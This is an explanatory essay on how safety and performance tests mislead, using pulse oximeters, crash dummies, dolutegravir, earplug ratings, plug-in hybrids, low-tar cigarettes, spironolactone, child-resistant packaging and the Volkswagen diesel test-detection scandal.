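With pulse oximeters, the people missing from the sample affected the instrument itself. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates how much of the haemoglobin in arterial blood is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light, and haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so a small part of the absorption rises and falls with the pulse. The device divides that pulsing part by the steady part for each colour, which should cancel out skin, bone and anything else that does not pulse, and then takes a ratio:

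> R = (pulsing red ÷ steady red) / (pulsing infrared ÷ steady infrared)

A common textbook approximation is that oxygen saturation, in per cent, equals 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.5 gives a reading of 97.5% and an R of 1 gives 85%. Manufacturers can't derive the exact curve from physics, so they fit it to measurements from volunteers. The volunteers breathe air with progressively less oxygen while technicians measure the oxygen in their arterial blood, and the manufacturer fits a curve to the pairs of R and measured saturation. If nearly all the volunteers have light skin, the curve mainly reflects measurements taken through light skin.

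The device tends to read too high in people with dark skin. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs more red light than infrared, but this absorption does not pulse, so in theory the division removes its effect. One explanation for the error is that the red lamp emits a band of wavelengths and melanin filters out the shorter ones. The light that reaches the blood then differs from the light used to fit the curve, the red signal pulses less, and R comes out too low.

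*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding and colleagues, 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within minutes of each other. It counted how often a reading of 92% to 96%, which most doctors would find acceptable, came from a patient whose true saturation was dangerously low (below 88%). At the University of Michigan hospital, this happened in 11.7% of such readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In older data from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

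The study was limited because it relied on patients' recorded race, which is a rough guide to skin colour, and covered only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood test. Still, the gap appeared in both datasets, and Jubran and Tobin had already reported larger oximeter errors in Black patients in 1990. During the Covid-19 pandemic, doctors used oximeter readings to decide who needed oxygen and certain drugs. Fawzy and colleagues (2022) found that hospitals were late to recognise, or never recognised, that some Black and Hispanic patients qualified for treatment.

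The FDA's 2013 guidance for these devices recommended a study of at least ten healthy volunteers, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should be "darkly pigmented". The manufacturer then pooled all the readings. For most sensors, passing required a typical error, calculated as the root mean square, of no more than 3 percentage points.

Suppose a device has a typical error of 2 points for eight light-skinned volunteers and 5 points for two dark-skinned volunteers, with the same number of readings from each person. The pooled error is the square root of (0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 5²), or 2.9 points, and the device passes. The manufacturer included the recommended number of dark-skinned people but still approved a device that fails badly for them. Testing 1,000 volunteers in the same proportions would give the same result.

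In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that addresses both problems. It recommends testing at least 150 participants whose skin tones span a ten-tone colour scale, at least a quarter of them dark-skinned. It also recommends that manufacturers compare an oximeter's errors between skin tones instead of relying on the pooled figure. The FDA had not issued a final version by the end of 2025. Even final guidance would not be legally binding, and it would not by itself remove the oximeters that hospitals already own.

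### Crash dummies

It is also unclear how well car crash ratings apply to women, because American regulators have no dummy for a woman of average size. The standard dummy in American frontal tests, the Hybrid III male, is about 175 cm tall and weighs about 78 kg, roughly the size of the average American man in the 1970s. The usual female dummy is about 150 cm tall and weighs 49 kg, so it is smaller than about 95% of women. Its designers made it largely by scaling down the male one.

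IIHS uses a small dummy in its side test, which makes sense if small people are at greatest risk. But women's bodies also differ from men's in the neck, the shape of the pelvis and the distribution of muscle, and engineers can only design against injuries that their dummy can detect.

Estimates of how much more likely women are than men to be hurt in a similar crash vary widely. *Vulnerability of Female Drivers Involved in Motor Vehicle Crashes* (Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall, 2011) found that belted female drivers had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted male drivers. Forman and colleagues (2019) found that women had 73% higher odds of serious injury in frontal crashes. The gap in deaths is smaller and has been shrinking. In 2022 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that women were about 18% more likely than men to die in a similar impact in cars from before 2010, and about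 6% more likely in cars from 2010 to 2020. For the newest cars the estimate was about 3%, which could be due to chance.

Some of the difference in injuries between women and men comes from what they drive and how they crash. Brumbelow and Jermakian, two IIHS researchers, reported in 2021 that women in frontal crashes were three times as likely as men to have a moderate injury, such as a broken bone, and twice as likely to have a serious one. But men more often drove pickups, and in two-vehicle crashes they were more often in the striking vehicle. When the researchers limited the comparison to similar crashes, women were only slightly more likely to be seriously hurt. They were still about twice as likely to have a moderate injury, and much of the remaining difference came from leg injuries.

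A health service that wants to know how many women will arrive with crash injuries should use the raw figure, since it reflects the cars women drive and the crashes they have. A better dummy can only help with the part of that figure that is due to women's bodies. Brumbelow and Jermakian also found that women benefited at least as much as men from being in cars with good ratings rather than poor ones. So a test built mostly around a male body has helped protect women, though apparently it hasn't protected their legs well enough.

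THOR-05F, a new female crash-test dummy, is meant to help with this. Its designers based its shape and responses on data from women's bodies and gave it far more sensors than the old dummy, including in the legs. The US Department of Transportation presented the finished design in November 2025, but NHTSA must still adopt a formal rule before the dummy can be used in its official ratings and safety standards. Like the old dummy, THOR-05F represents a very small woman, so adopting it would still leave no dummy that represents the average woman.

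### An HIV drug in pregnancy

Companies rarely enrol pregnant women in trials before a drug is approved, and they usually require women who might become pregnant to use contraception. Dolutegravir, a very effective HIV drug, came into wide use after trials of this kind. Botswana adopted it as standard treatment in 2016. Researchers in the Tsepamo project were already recording births at large government hospitals there, so they were the first to see what happened when many women conceived while taking it.

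In May 2018 the researchers reported four neural tube defects, in which the brain or spinal cord does not form properly, among 426 births. The rate was 0.94%, compared with about 0.12% among women on other HIV drugs. Regulators issued warnings, and some countries kept women of childbearing age on efavirenz, an older drug with more side effects, while the researchers continued to count cases.

| Report | Births after dolutegravir at conception | Neural tube defects | Rate |
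|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 426 | 4 | 0.94% |
| 2019 | 1,683 | 5 | 0.30% |
| 2020 | 3,591 | 7 | 0.19% |
| 2022 | 9,460 | 10 | 0.11% |

By 2022 the rate was about the same as with other HIV drugs, even counting the four cases that first raised concern. Among the 9,034 births added after the first report, there were six defects, or 0.07%. The first cluster looks like mostly chance. If the true rate was 0.1%, four or more cases would occur in about one of every thousand groups of 426 births, but researchers who monitor many drugs and many birth defects will sometimes see a cluster that unlikely.

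The World Health Organization recommended dolutegravir for everyone, including women who might become pregnant, in July 2019. The 2018 warning was still reasonable, because 426 births were too few to distinguish a coincidence from an eightfold increase in risk. The number was small because earlier research had excluded women who might conceive. An ordinary trial in pregnant women would not have settled the question, because the neural tube closes about four weeks after conception, before many women know they are pregnant. One later trial of dolutegravir, called VESTED, enrolled women who were at least 14 weeks pregnant.

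### The defence of narrow samples

Investigators have good reasons for testing narrow samples, the most obvious being safety. But excluding people from a drug trial protects them only if doctors also avoid prescribing them the drug later, or if someone studies them next under close supervision. Otherwise, those who are prescribed it run the same risk with less monitoring and no comparison group. The safety argument hardly applies to crash tests and oximeter studies, because dummies can't be injured and a healthy volunteer with dark skin runs no obvious extra risk.

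Another argument for testing healthier, more uniform groups is statistical power, the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. Results are noisier in varied samples, and Lees, Hanlon and colleagues confirm that patients with several illnesses are less likely to complete a trial. But when a trial measures harm, including vulnerable people often increases its power, because the trial needs enough deaths or injuries to detect a difference. If 1% of healthy people and 8% of frail people suffer an event each year, collecting 100 events in a year takes 10,000 healthy people but only 1,250 frail ones. This may be why the large heart trials of the diabetes drugs recruited such ill patients.

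The best argument for generalizing from a narrow trial is that relative effects tend to carry over to other patients. This works well when the product acts on everyone in the same way, and the benefit women get from good-rated cars is consistent with that. It fails when the untested group responds through a different mechanism. Testing an oximeter only on light skin gives no ratio for estimating its error on dark skin, and a trial without pregnancies gives no data on birth defects to extrapolate from.

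### Proportional samples and over-sampling

Critics of narrow trials often ask for *proportional sampling*, in which each group's share of the sample matches its share of the users. This gives a fair estimate of average harm but is a poor way to learn about a small group. Suppose frail people make up 2% of a product's users, and the product harms 8% of them and 1% of everyone else. A proportional test of 1,000 people would include 20 frail people. There is about a one in five chance that none of the 20 would be harmed, and the testers could then easily conclude that frail people are not at risk.

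The alternative is *over-sampling*, in which testers make a group a larger share of participants than it is of users. If 300 of the 1,000 participants are frail, about 24 of them will be harmed, enough for a usable estimate. But the overall rate will then be too high. With 24 frail people and 7 others harmed, the test shows 3.1%, while the true average among users is 1.14%. Testers have to correct this by reweighting the results to match each group's share of users. They should also publish the separate rates, since the average understates the risk to frail buyers.

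Over-sampling is practical even in very large trials. Swanton, Bachtiar and colleagues (2025) describe a trial in England of a blood test for many kinds of cancer. The organisers invited most participants from central health service lists, so they could choose whom to approach instead of waiting for volunteers, and they over-sampled older people.

Testers can recruit the right people only if they know whom to look for. Oximeter testers had reason to know from 1990 onwards, and could easily have recruited more dark-skinned volunteers. Before 2018 nobody had a comparable reason to suspect that dolutegravir might affect the neural tube, and a test large enough to rule that out would have needed thousands of women to conceive while taking the drug. The Tsepamo researchers could investigate the alarm because they were recording all births at their hospitals, including those to women on other HIV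 drugs and women without HIV.

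## What happens when users do not follow the conditions of the test?

A test on the right people can still give the wrong answer if they later use the product differently. Every test relies on assumptions about use, for example that an earplug sits deep in the ear canal or that a driver charges the car overnight. Some users can't use the product as assumed, because nobody trained them or because their hands or ears don't suit it. Others could but don't, usually because it is a nuisance or costs them money. Others change their behaviour because of the product, as smokers do when they buy weaker cigarettes and draw harder on them.

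How to correct a test result depends on which of these is happening. If users can't or don't follow the conditions, researchers can measure how often and adjust the result, as with the skipped precaution in the invented example. But if people change their behavior in response to a new product, a correction based on how they used the old one may be wrong.

### Earplugs and earmuffs

In the United States, every earplug and earmuff on sale carries a Noise Reduction Rating in decibels (dB). *Personal attenuation ratings versus derated noise reduction ratings for hearing protection devices* (Murphy, Gong and Karch, 2022) describes how laboratories measure it. A technician fits the protector on each of ten people three times, and finds the quietest sounds they can hear at several pitches with and without it. The difference is the protector's *attenuation*, the amount by which it reduces sound.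 To get the rating, the laboratory subtracts two standard deviations from the average attenuation, then another 3 dB because noises differ in pitch. About 98% of people should get at least that much protection if their protectors fit as well as they did when the technician fitted them in the test.

Researchers have also tested the hearing of workers who wore their protectors as they did on the job. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) summarised 20 such studies in 1998.

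| Protector | Rating on the label (dB) | Average rating in the field (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| E-A-R foam earplug | 29 | 12.5 |
| Ultra-Fit premoulded earplug | 21 | 5.8 |
| V-51R premoulded earplug | 23 | 0.1 |
| Earmuffs, various models | 21 to 25 | 13.8 |

The field ratings are the protection that 84% of wearers achieved. The label uses a stricter standard of 98%, so the real gap is wider than the table suggests. Earmuffs did comparatively well, probably because they are hard to put on badly. Results for the same product also varied a lot, with field ratings for the E-A-R plug ranging from 5 to 23 dB across 15 groups of workers.

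NIOSH therefore told employers to *derate* the labels, that is, to subtract 25% from the rating of earmuffs, 50% from that of earplugs the wearer rolls or shapes, and 70% from that of all other earplugs. Suppose a worker spends eight hours in noise of 98 dBA (decibels on a scale that weights pitches roughly as the ear does) and wears foam plugs labelled 29 dB. The rating was designed for a different scale, so the employer must take off 7 dB to use it with dBA. NIOSH's limit is 85 dBA over eight hours, and each extra 3 dB halves the time allowed:

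> minutes allowed = 480 / 2^((level at the ear − 85) / 3)

The table also includes the 50% correction that OSHA, the US regulator of workplace safety, recommends for estimating real protection.

| Method | Assumed protection | Noise at the ear | Time allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label as printed | 29 − 7 = 22 dB | 76 dBA | No limit |
| OSHA's correction | (29 − 7) ÷ 2 = 11 dB | 87 dBA | 5 hours 2 minutes |
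| NIOSH's derating | (29 × 0.5) − 7 = 7.5 dB | 90.5 dBA | 2 hours 15 minutes |

The worker is safe all day if the printed rating is correct, but under NIOSH's derating about 28 times as much sound energy reaches the ear, and the worker exceeds the daily limit before lunch. The same calculation for the V-51R plug gives 23 × 0.3 − 7 = −0.1 dB, or effectively no protection.

Derating allows for badly fitted earplugs but not for workers who take them out. NIOSH warns that a protector that reduces noise by 30 dB gives only 15 dB of effective protection over an eight-hour day if the worker removes it for a total of 30 minutes. By NIOSH's own 3 dB rule, the protection is closer to 12 dB, because nearly all the sound energy reaches the ear during those 30 minutes.

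A better solution is to change the test. Royster and colleagues compared methods across several laboratories in 1996 and found that results predicted protection at work much better when untrained people put in the earplugs themselves. The American standards body adopted this *subject-fit* method in 1997. Australia, New Zealand and Brazil use ratings from inexperienced subjects without derating them. But US law requires the technician-fitted rating on the label, and OSHA (2021) still called a subject-fit rating from the Environmental Protection Agency "proposed".

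Even a subject-fit rating describes a group, but workers need to know how well they are protected individually. Murphy and colleagues reexamined four studies that had measured individual workers' protection and found that derating failed to predict most of the results. In one study, about 53% of factory workers in the Chinese province of Jiangsu either missed their target on the first attempt or put the plugs in incorrectly. Individual training greatly improved protection, so many of these workers seem to have failed to meet the test conditions only because nobody had shown them how.

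In January 2025, NIOSH's *Individual Fit-Testing Recommendation for Hearing Protection Devices* replaced derating with advice to measure each worker's protection at the worksite. Commercial systems can now do this, some in a few seconds. According to OSHA's *Hearing Protector Fit Testing* (2026), individual fit testing is best practice but not legally required. Employers must still use one of the older approved methods, often the label rating, to choose which protectors to offer.

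### Plug-in hybrids

The official fuel figures for plug-in hybrid cars depend on a guess about how often drivers charge them. A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains, and a petrol or diesel engine that takes over when the battery runs down. European laboratories measure its emissions with a charged battery and with an empty one. Regulators then combine the two results using a *utility factor*, the share of driving they assume will be electric:

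> official CO₂ = (utility factor × CO₂ with a charged battery) + ((1 − utility factor) × CO₂ with an empty battery)

Suppose a car emits no carbon dioxide when it runs on the battery and 150 g/km when the battery is empty. If the official calculation assumes that owners drive 80% of their distance on electricity (the utility factor), the car's official figure is 30 g/km. If owners drive only 40% of their distance on electricity, half the assumed share, the car emits 90 g/km. That is three times the official figure, even though both laboratory measurements were right.

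New cars in the EU have had to carry meters that record total fuel use and distance since 2021. Manufacturers, garages and inspectors collect the readings. According to the European Environment Agency, the latest set covers 9.9 million cars and vans registered from 2021 to 2024.

In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) analysed the readings from cars registered up to 2023. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265% more carbon dioxide than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 401% more. For cars without a plug, the gap was only 18% to 19%. Both kinds of car go through the same laboratory procedure, so differences in speed or weather between the laboratory and the road can't explain most of the plug-in gap. Díaz and colleagues attribute that gap mainly to overestimating the share of electric driving.

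The latest figures come from *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis of the European data by T&E, which campaigns for cleaner transport. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted 138 g/km on average, against an official 28 g/km. For those registered in 2024, the figures were 145 and 24. The ratio rose from about five to about six, but much of that increase came from the fall in the official figure. The gap grew less sharply, from 110 to 121 g/km. Buyers and climate officials may care more that the 2024 plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less than conventional cars.

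The newest figures are also the least certain. Meters are easiest to read when a car comes in for maintenance, so Díaz and colleagues had data on 54% of plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 but only 16% of those registered in 2023. Expensive models that send their readings wirelessly may be over-represented. T&E's 2024 figures, from 220,000 cars, may have the same problem, although nothing suggests that it could explain a sixfold difference.

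Many owners of plug-in hybrids could charge them more often than they do. Plötz and colleagues estimated in 2022 that private owners in Europe drove about 45% to 49% of their distance on electricity, and company-car drivers only 11% to 15%. Company drivers often have a fuel card, so their employer pays for petrol, while they may have to pay for electricity at home. The official figure can therefore be wrong without anyone cheating, unlike in the diesel emissions scandal.

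Regulators know the actual electric share, so they can put it into the formula. The EU planned to lower the utility factor in two steps, in 2025 and 2027. T&E reports that carmakers are lobbying to cancel the second step, and negotiations over the rules were still going on in autumn 2026. Even an accurate utility factor would need regular revision, because the share of company cars, electricity prices and battery range all change.

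### Low-tar cigarettes

Cigarette tests made a wrong assumption about how people smoke, and smokers also adjusted their behaviour to the product. From 1967 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had cigarettes tested on a machine that took a two-second, 35 ml puff once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. The laboratory weighed the tar and nicotine that collected on a filter pad. Because the machine puffed on every brand in the same way, it gave a fair comparison of their tar and nicotine yields under those conditions.

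Cigarette manufacturers lowered the test results partly by putting tiny ventilation holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. But David Burns, an editor of a government report on these cigarettes, told CancerNetwork that the holes were exactly where smokers put their lips or fingers. Suppose air from the holes makes up half of each puff the machine takes, so a 35 ml puff contains 17.5 ml of smoke. A smoker who covers the holes and takes a 50 ml puff gets 50 ml of smoke, nearly three times as much.

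Smokers wanted nicotine, and if one puff delivered less of it, they could take bigger puffs, puff more often or smoke more cigarettes. Researchers call this *compensatory smoking*, and many smokers may not have noticed they were doing it. The tar comes in the same smoke as the nicotine, so smokers who got their usual nicotine also got much of their usual tar.

In 1999 the US health secretary, Donna Shalala, asked government agencies to review how machine measurements of cigarettes relate to disease. The result was the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields* (2001), usually called Monograph 13. It concluded that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had brought no demonstrable benefit to public health, even though average machine-measured tar had fallen by about two-thirds. *Does smoking of ultra-low 'tar' cigarettes result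 in reduced intake of 'tar'* (2002), by Robinson, Stiles and colleagues at the cigarette manufacturer R.J. Reynolds, quotes the monograph's explanation that smokers "regulate their intake of nicotine" to sustain their addiction.

Several older studies, however, had found slightly less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or lower-tar cigarettes than among others who smoked the same number a day. But comparing people who smoke the same number leaves out the effect of smoking more, which is one of the main ways smokers compensate for a weaker cigarette. People who choose "light" cigarettes may also differ from other smokers in how much they worry about their health.

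A harsher machine test would not fully solve the problem. Canada developed one that takes larger and more frequent puffs and blocks the ventilation holes. It gives higher readings, but it still puffs on every cigarette the same way, whereas smokers puff differently on different cigarettes. It would be better to measure smokers themselves, for example by testing their blood or saliva for cotinine, a breakdown product of nicotine.

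In November 2008 the FTC withdrew the guidance that had allowed companies to advertise tar and nicotine figures from its method. In 2009 Congress banned the words "light", "low" and "mild" on cigarettes unless the Food and Drug Administration gave permission. By then smokers had been using those figures to choose brands for about forty years. Some had probably switched to a light brand instead of quitting, and the test may have left them worse off than if there had been no test.

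### How common is behavioural compensation?

In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that seat belts and other required equipment had not reduced American road deaths overall, because people who felt safer drove more dangerously and killed more pedestrians. If he was right, a crash test could correctly show that the equipment protects a driver in a given crash, even though requiring it did not reduce total deaths.

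Later work on seat belts mostly contradicted him. Cohen and Einav's 2003 study of seat-belt laws in American states found that belt use reduced deaths among people in cars, with no significant rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. The reduction was smaller than the government had predicted. Some drivers may have compensated for wearing a belt by driving less carefully, but a simpler possible explanation is that reckless drivers are the last to start wearing one.

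Smokers compensate more than drivers do, probably because they get quick feedback from the nicotine and can correct a shortfall with the next puff. Drivers rarely notice that their chance of dying in a crash has fallen, and most are not trying to keep it at a particular level. So testers should worry most about compensation when a product reduces what its users want from it, and less when users don't notice the protection.

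### Spironolactone after the trial

After the RALES trial of spironolactone, a heart-failure drug, both the patients who took it and the way doctors used it changed. RALES had restricted who could take the drug and controlled their treatment. Most patients took a low dose, about 25 mg a day. Investigators measured potassium every four weeks for the first twelve weeks, then every three months for the rest of the first year, and every six months after that. If potassium rose too far, they could reduce the dose or stop the drug. The low rate of severe hyperkalaemia in RALES therefore applies to selected patients whose doctors monitored them regularly.

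Juurlink and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of Hyperkalemia after Publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, examined what happened in Ontario. They used health records for people aged 66 and over, whereas the average age in RALES was about 65. Among those who had recently been in hospital for heart failure and were taking ACE inhibitors, heart drugs that also raise potassium, they found these changes:

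| Per 1,000 patients | 1994 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions for spironolactone | 34 | 149 |
| Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| Deaths in hospital associated with hyperkalaemia | 0.3 | 2.0 |

The prescription rate rose sharply soon after RALES appeared in 1999. Juurlink and colleagues estimated that in 2001 Ontario had about 560 more admissions for hyperkalaemia and 73 more deaths than earlier trends would have predicted. They found no significant fall in deaths from all causes or in readmissions for heart failure, although RALES gave reason to expect both.

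Spironolactone probably caused a large share of the increase in admissions, because the timing fits and the drug raises potassium by a known mechanism. But these figures don't prove that it caused every extra admission. Doctors were prescribing more beta-blockers in the same period, and those can also raise potassium. The records also didn't show which patients had their blood tested on schedule.

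*Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei et al., 2010) did not find the same harm in Tayside, a region of Scotland, among patients who received the drug between 1994 and 2007. Prescriptions rose steeply there too after RALES, but hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia did not, and high potassium readings outside hospital became less common. Doctors had also begun to test patients' blood more often.

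Scottish doctors probably followed the trial's monitoring more closely than doctors in Ontario. If so, the RALES result could hold outside the trial when doctors prescribed the drug with the same precautions. This comparison isn't enough to confirm that, because Tayside is much smaller than Ontario and its patients and prescribing habits may have differed in other ways. Better monitoring also finds more mild cases, so the fall in high readings is more convincing.

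A doctor who wanted to apply the RALES results properly in 1999 would have needed to check that the trial would have accepted the patient and that someone would measure the patient's potassium the next month. The Ontario averages can't show how often neither condition was met.

### Packages that children must fail to open

The US test for child-resistant packaging avoids many of these problems because children and older adults try to open the package themselves, and the company counts how many succeed. Since 1970 American law has let regulators require such packaging for medicines and household poisons.

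The children are between 42 and 51 months old. They work in pairs, usually at a nursery, and have five minutes to open the package however they like. If they fail, a tester shows them how it opens, without explaining, and tells them they may use their teeth. They then have another five minutes. When the company tests the full 200 children, the package passes if at least 85% fail to open it before the demonstration and at least 80% fail over the whole ten minutes. Blister packs follow a different rule, which counts how many pills a child gets out.

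Adults must be able to use child-resistant packaging. In the test, 100 people aged 50 to 70, most of them women, get five minutes to open a package and, where relevant, close it, with only the printed instructions to help them. They then get one minute to do the same with an identical package. At least 90% must succeed both times. Before 1995 the adults in the test were 18 to 45, so a cap could pass even if most older people couldn't open it. Regulators changed the ages partly because adults who struggle with a cap tend to leave it off, so it no longer protects children.

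This test covers much of what the technician-fitted earplug test misses. Nobody trains the adults, and the demonstration gives the children more help than they would usually get at home. The children are also older than most of those who swallow medicines by accident, who are usually one or two, so a package that stops them should stop most toddlers. Rodgers estimated in 1996 that child-resistant packaging had cut deaths of young children from swallowed prescription medicines by up to 45% compared with what would have happened without it.

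The adult panel excludes people over 70 and anyone with an illness, injury or disability that would interfere with the test. Adults who fail to open the package get two ordinary packages to try, and if they can't open those either, their failure doesn't count. This keeps a person's difficulty with all caps from counting against the one being tested, but it also removes many people with severe arthritis, who often have a lot of medicine at home.

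The test also does not show what adults do with the package at home. The economist Kip Viscusi argued in 1984 that safety caps had a "lulling effect" on parents, who trusted the cap and took less care over where they kept the bottle, or left it open because it was awkward to close. He found no clear fall in aspirin poisonings attributable to the caps. Rodgers's later estimate, for prescription medicines, suggests that any such effect did not cancel out the caps' benefit, but both researchers had to infer from trends over time what would have happened without the caps.

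Adults also take pills out of the package altogether, whereas children in the test always start with a closed one. In a 2020 paper, Agarwal and colleagues studied calls to American poison centres and found that in roughly half of the cases in which young children had got hold of pills, someone had already removed the pills from their original container. Some people had put them in a weekly organiser, and others had left them on a counter or in a bag.

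## How do tests mislead when products are built to pass them or results are over-read?

Manufacturers can undermine a test too, because they usually know its conditions before they design the product. Some cheat by making a product that behaves differently under test or by hiding a bad result. Others stay within the rules but design for the conditions the test covers and neglect the rest. Even when the manufacturer is honest and the test is sound, buyers or officials sometimes conclude more from the result than it supports.

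### How diesel cars passed in the laboratory

Diesel engines give off nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form ozone and fine particles in the air and so shorten lives. For decades regulators measured these emissions only in a laboratory. The car stood on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn in place, while a driver followed a speed prescribed for each second. The main American cycle, called FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 17.8 km and averages 34 km/h. The speeds and temperatures are public, which lets any laboratory repeat the test but also lets a manufacturer write software that detects it.

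Manufacturers had a reason to do so, because controlling NOx is expensive. Feeding exhaust gas back into the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filters would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, not the 120,000 the rules required. Another device, the NOx trap, stores NOx but needs extra fuel every few minutes to clear itself.

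Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed Volkswagen's method from the engine software and its technical documents. It worked roughly like this:

1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. If they were within wide limits, as they usually were, it assumed a test was under way and ran the emission controls fully.
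2. It then compared the distance driven so far with stored curves. Each pair of curves set an upper and a lower bound around one or more official test cycles.
3. For the loosest of these profiles, later versions also checked the steering wheel, which nobody needs to turn on rollers. Turning it more than 20 degrees for over a second ruled out a test.
4. Once the car had strayed outside every stored profile, the software switched to a mode with weaker controls.

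This method didn't need to be accurate, because if the software wrongly classified a drive to the shops as a test, the car merely ran clean for a while. Cruder methods worked too. In the early 1990s General Motors sold Cadillacs that polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and it was always off during tests. Contag and colleagues also found a timer in the Fiat 500X that cut back the emission controls 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started. The European laboratory cycle took only about 20 minutes.

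### West Virginia University's road tests

Engineers at West Virginia University found the excess by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the work with an award of about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The team attached portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them around California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). A state laboratory also ran two of the cars through the official cycle.

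| Car | NOx control | NOx on the laboratory cycle (limit 0.043 g/km) | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | NOx trap | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 |
| B | Urea injection | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 |
| C | Urea injection | Not part of this comparison | 1 or less, but about 10 on a hilly rural route |

Cars A and B were a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat. In the laboratory, both emitted about half the legal limit or less.

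Faulty instruments can't explain the difference. The team ran its portable equipment alongside the laboratory's on car B, and the two NOx readings differed by less than 20% over the official cycle. The road tests also began with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions. Car B easily passed a more aggressive laboratory cycle. Car C used the same type of control as car B and met the limit on most routes, so the technology was capable of meeting it.

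Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to these three cars, and their measurements showed excess emissions but not the cause. Regulators then pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and in September 2015 it admitted using software to detect tests. About 11 million of its cars worldwide had the software. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, their NOx emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the standard.

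### How many people died?

Nobody can trace an individual death to Volkswagen's NOx, so researchers have to estimate the number of deaths with a series of models. Barrett, Speth and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of the Volkswagen emissions control defeat device on US public health*, multiplied the excess NOx per kilometre by the distance the 482,000 cars in the United States had driven. They used an atmospheric model to estimate how much more fine-particle pollution and ozone people breathed, and studies of air pollution and mortality to convert that into deaths. They repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their plausible ranges.

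The middle estimate was 59 early deaths in the United States from 2008 to 2015, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 150. Fixing all the cars by the end of 2016 would prevent about 130 more early deaths. The interval is wide partly because the figures for excess emissions came from 13 drives in cars A and B. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Public health impact and economic costs of Volkswagen's lack of compliance*, used a different model and reached a broadly similar estimate of 5 to 50 deaths for each year the cars were on the road.

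Excess diesel emissions did far more damage overall. In *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel NOx emissions*, Anenberg, Miller and colleagues (2017) estimated that NOx emitted above certification limits by diesel cars, trucks and buses in 11 large markets caused about 38,000 premature deaths worldwide in 2015 (95% confidence interval 23,000 to 47,000). ICCT (2017) estimated that about 1,100 of these deaths were in the United States, where trucks and buses did ten times as much harm as cars. These totals include Volkswagen's cars, but Anenberg and colleagues attribute the excess mainly to weak certification procedures, which legally allowed vehicles to emit more outside the laboratory.

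### Where cheating ends and legal design begins

After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and on average they emitted more than six times that limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The manufacturers mostly did not deny that their cars reduced emission controls in some conditions, but said the law permitted it.

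The rules allow some reduction in emission controls to protect the engine, which may need it on a steep climb, for example. But many European diesels emitted more NOx whenever the air was cooler than about 15°C, as it is for much of the year in northern Europe, while the laboratory test was run at 20°C to 30°C. A manufacturer could describe this as engine protection, and it could be done without software that detected the test.

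Courts and researchers disagree about how much of this is illegal. ICCT's *Reassessing NOx emissions from diesel cars* (2023) examined about 1,400 official tests of diesels approved before Europe introduced road testing. In around 42% of the tests, NOx was so high that ICCT considered it almost certain the car had a prohibited device. In July 2026, the High Court in London interpreted the ban more narrowly, as covering only devices whose purpose is to make the controls work differently when they sense the test cycle, according to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026). Of the 20 sample vehicles at the trial, the judge found such devices only in some Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars. Appeals are expected, according to Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* (2026).

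If a laboratory result is one-sixth of the real-world figure, it is useless for estimating the harm to people living beside a busy road, whether the manufacturer broke the law or followed it. The manufacturer's intent does matter for deciding whom to punish.

### What testing on the road changed

Europe responded by adding a test in ordinary traffic, called real-driving emissions (RDE). ICCT (2016) describes the EU's plan to phase it in. From January 2016 manufacturers had to measure new diesel models on the road, but only for monitoring. From September 2017 new models had to pass, though they could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 mg/km, or 168 mg/km. The multiplier was due to fall to 1.5 by January 2020, which would lower the road limit to 120 mg/km. On a public road the car's speed depends on traffic, so software can't recognise the test by comparing the journey with a stored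 curve.

The new road test seems to have worked. Researchers can check this with roadside sensors that measure the exhaust of passing cars, whose owners and makers have no chance to prepare. TU Dresden (2025), drawing on such measurements from across Europe, reports that NOx from new generations of diesel cars had long risen even as the limits tightened, and that emissions fell in line with the limits once manufacturers had to pass on the road. Other researchers who followed cars in traffic and sampled their exhaust found 86% less NOx from diesels approved under the road test than from those approved shortly before it. Yang, Rushton and Tate (*Detected or not*, 2025) asked whether emissions from the latest models are too low for roadside sensors to measure reliably.

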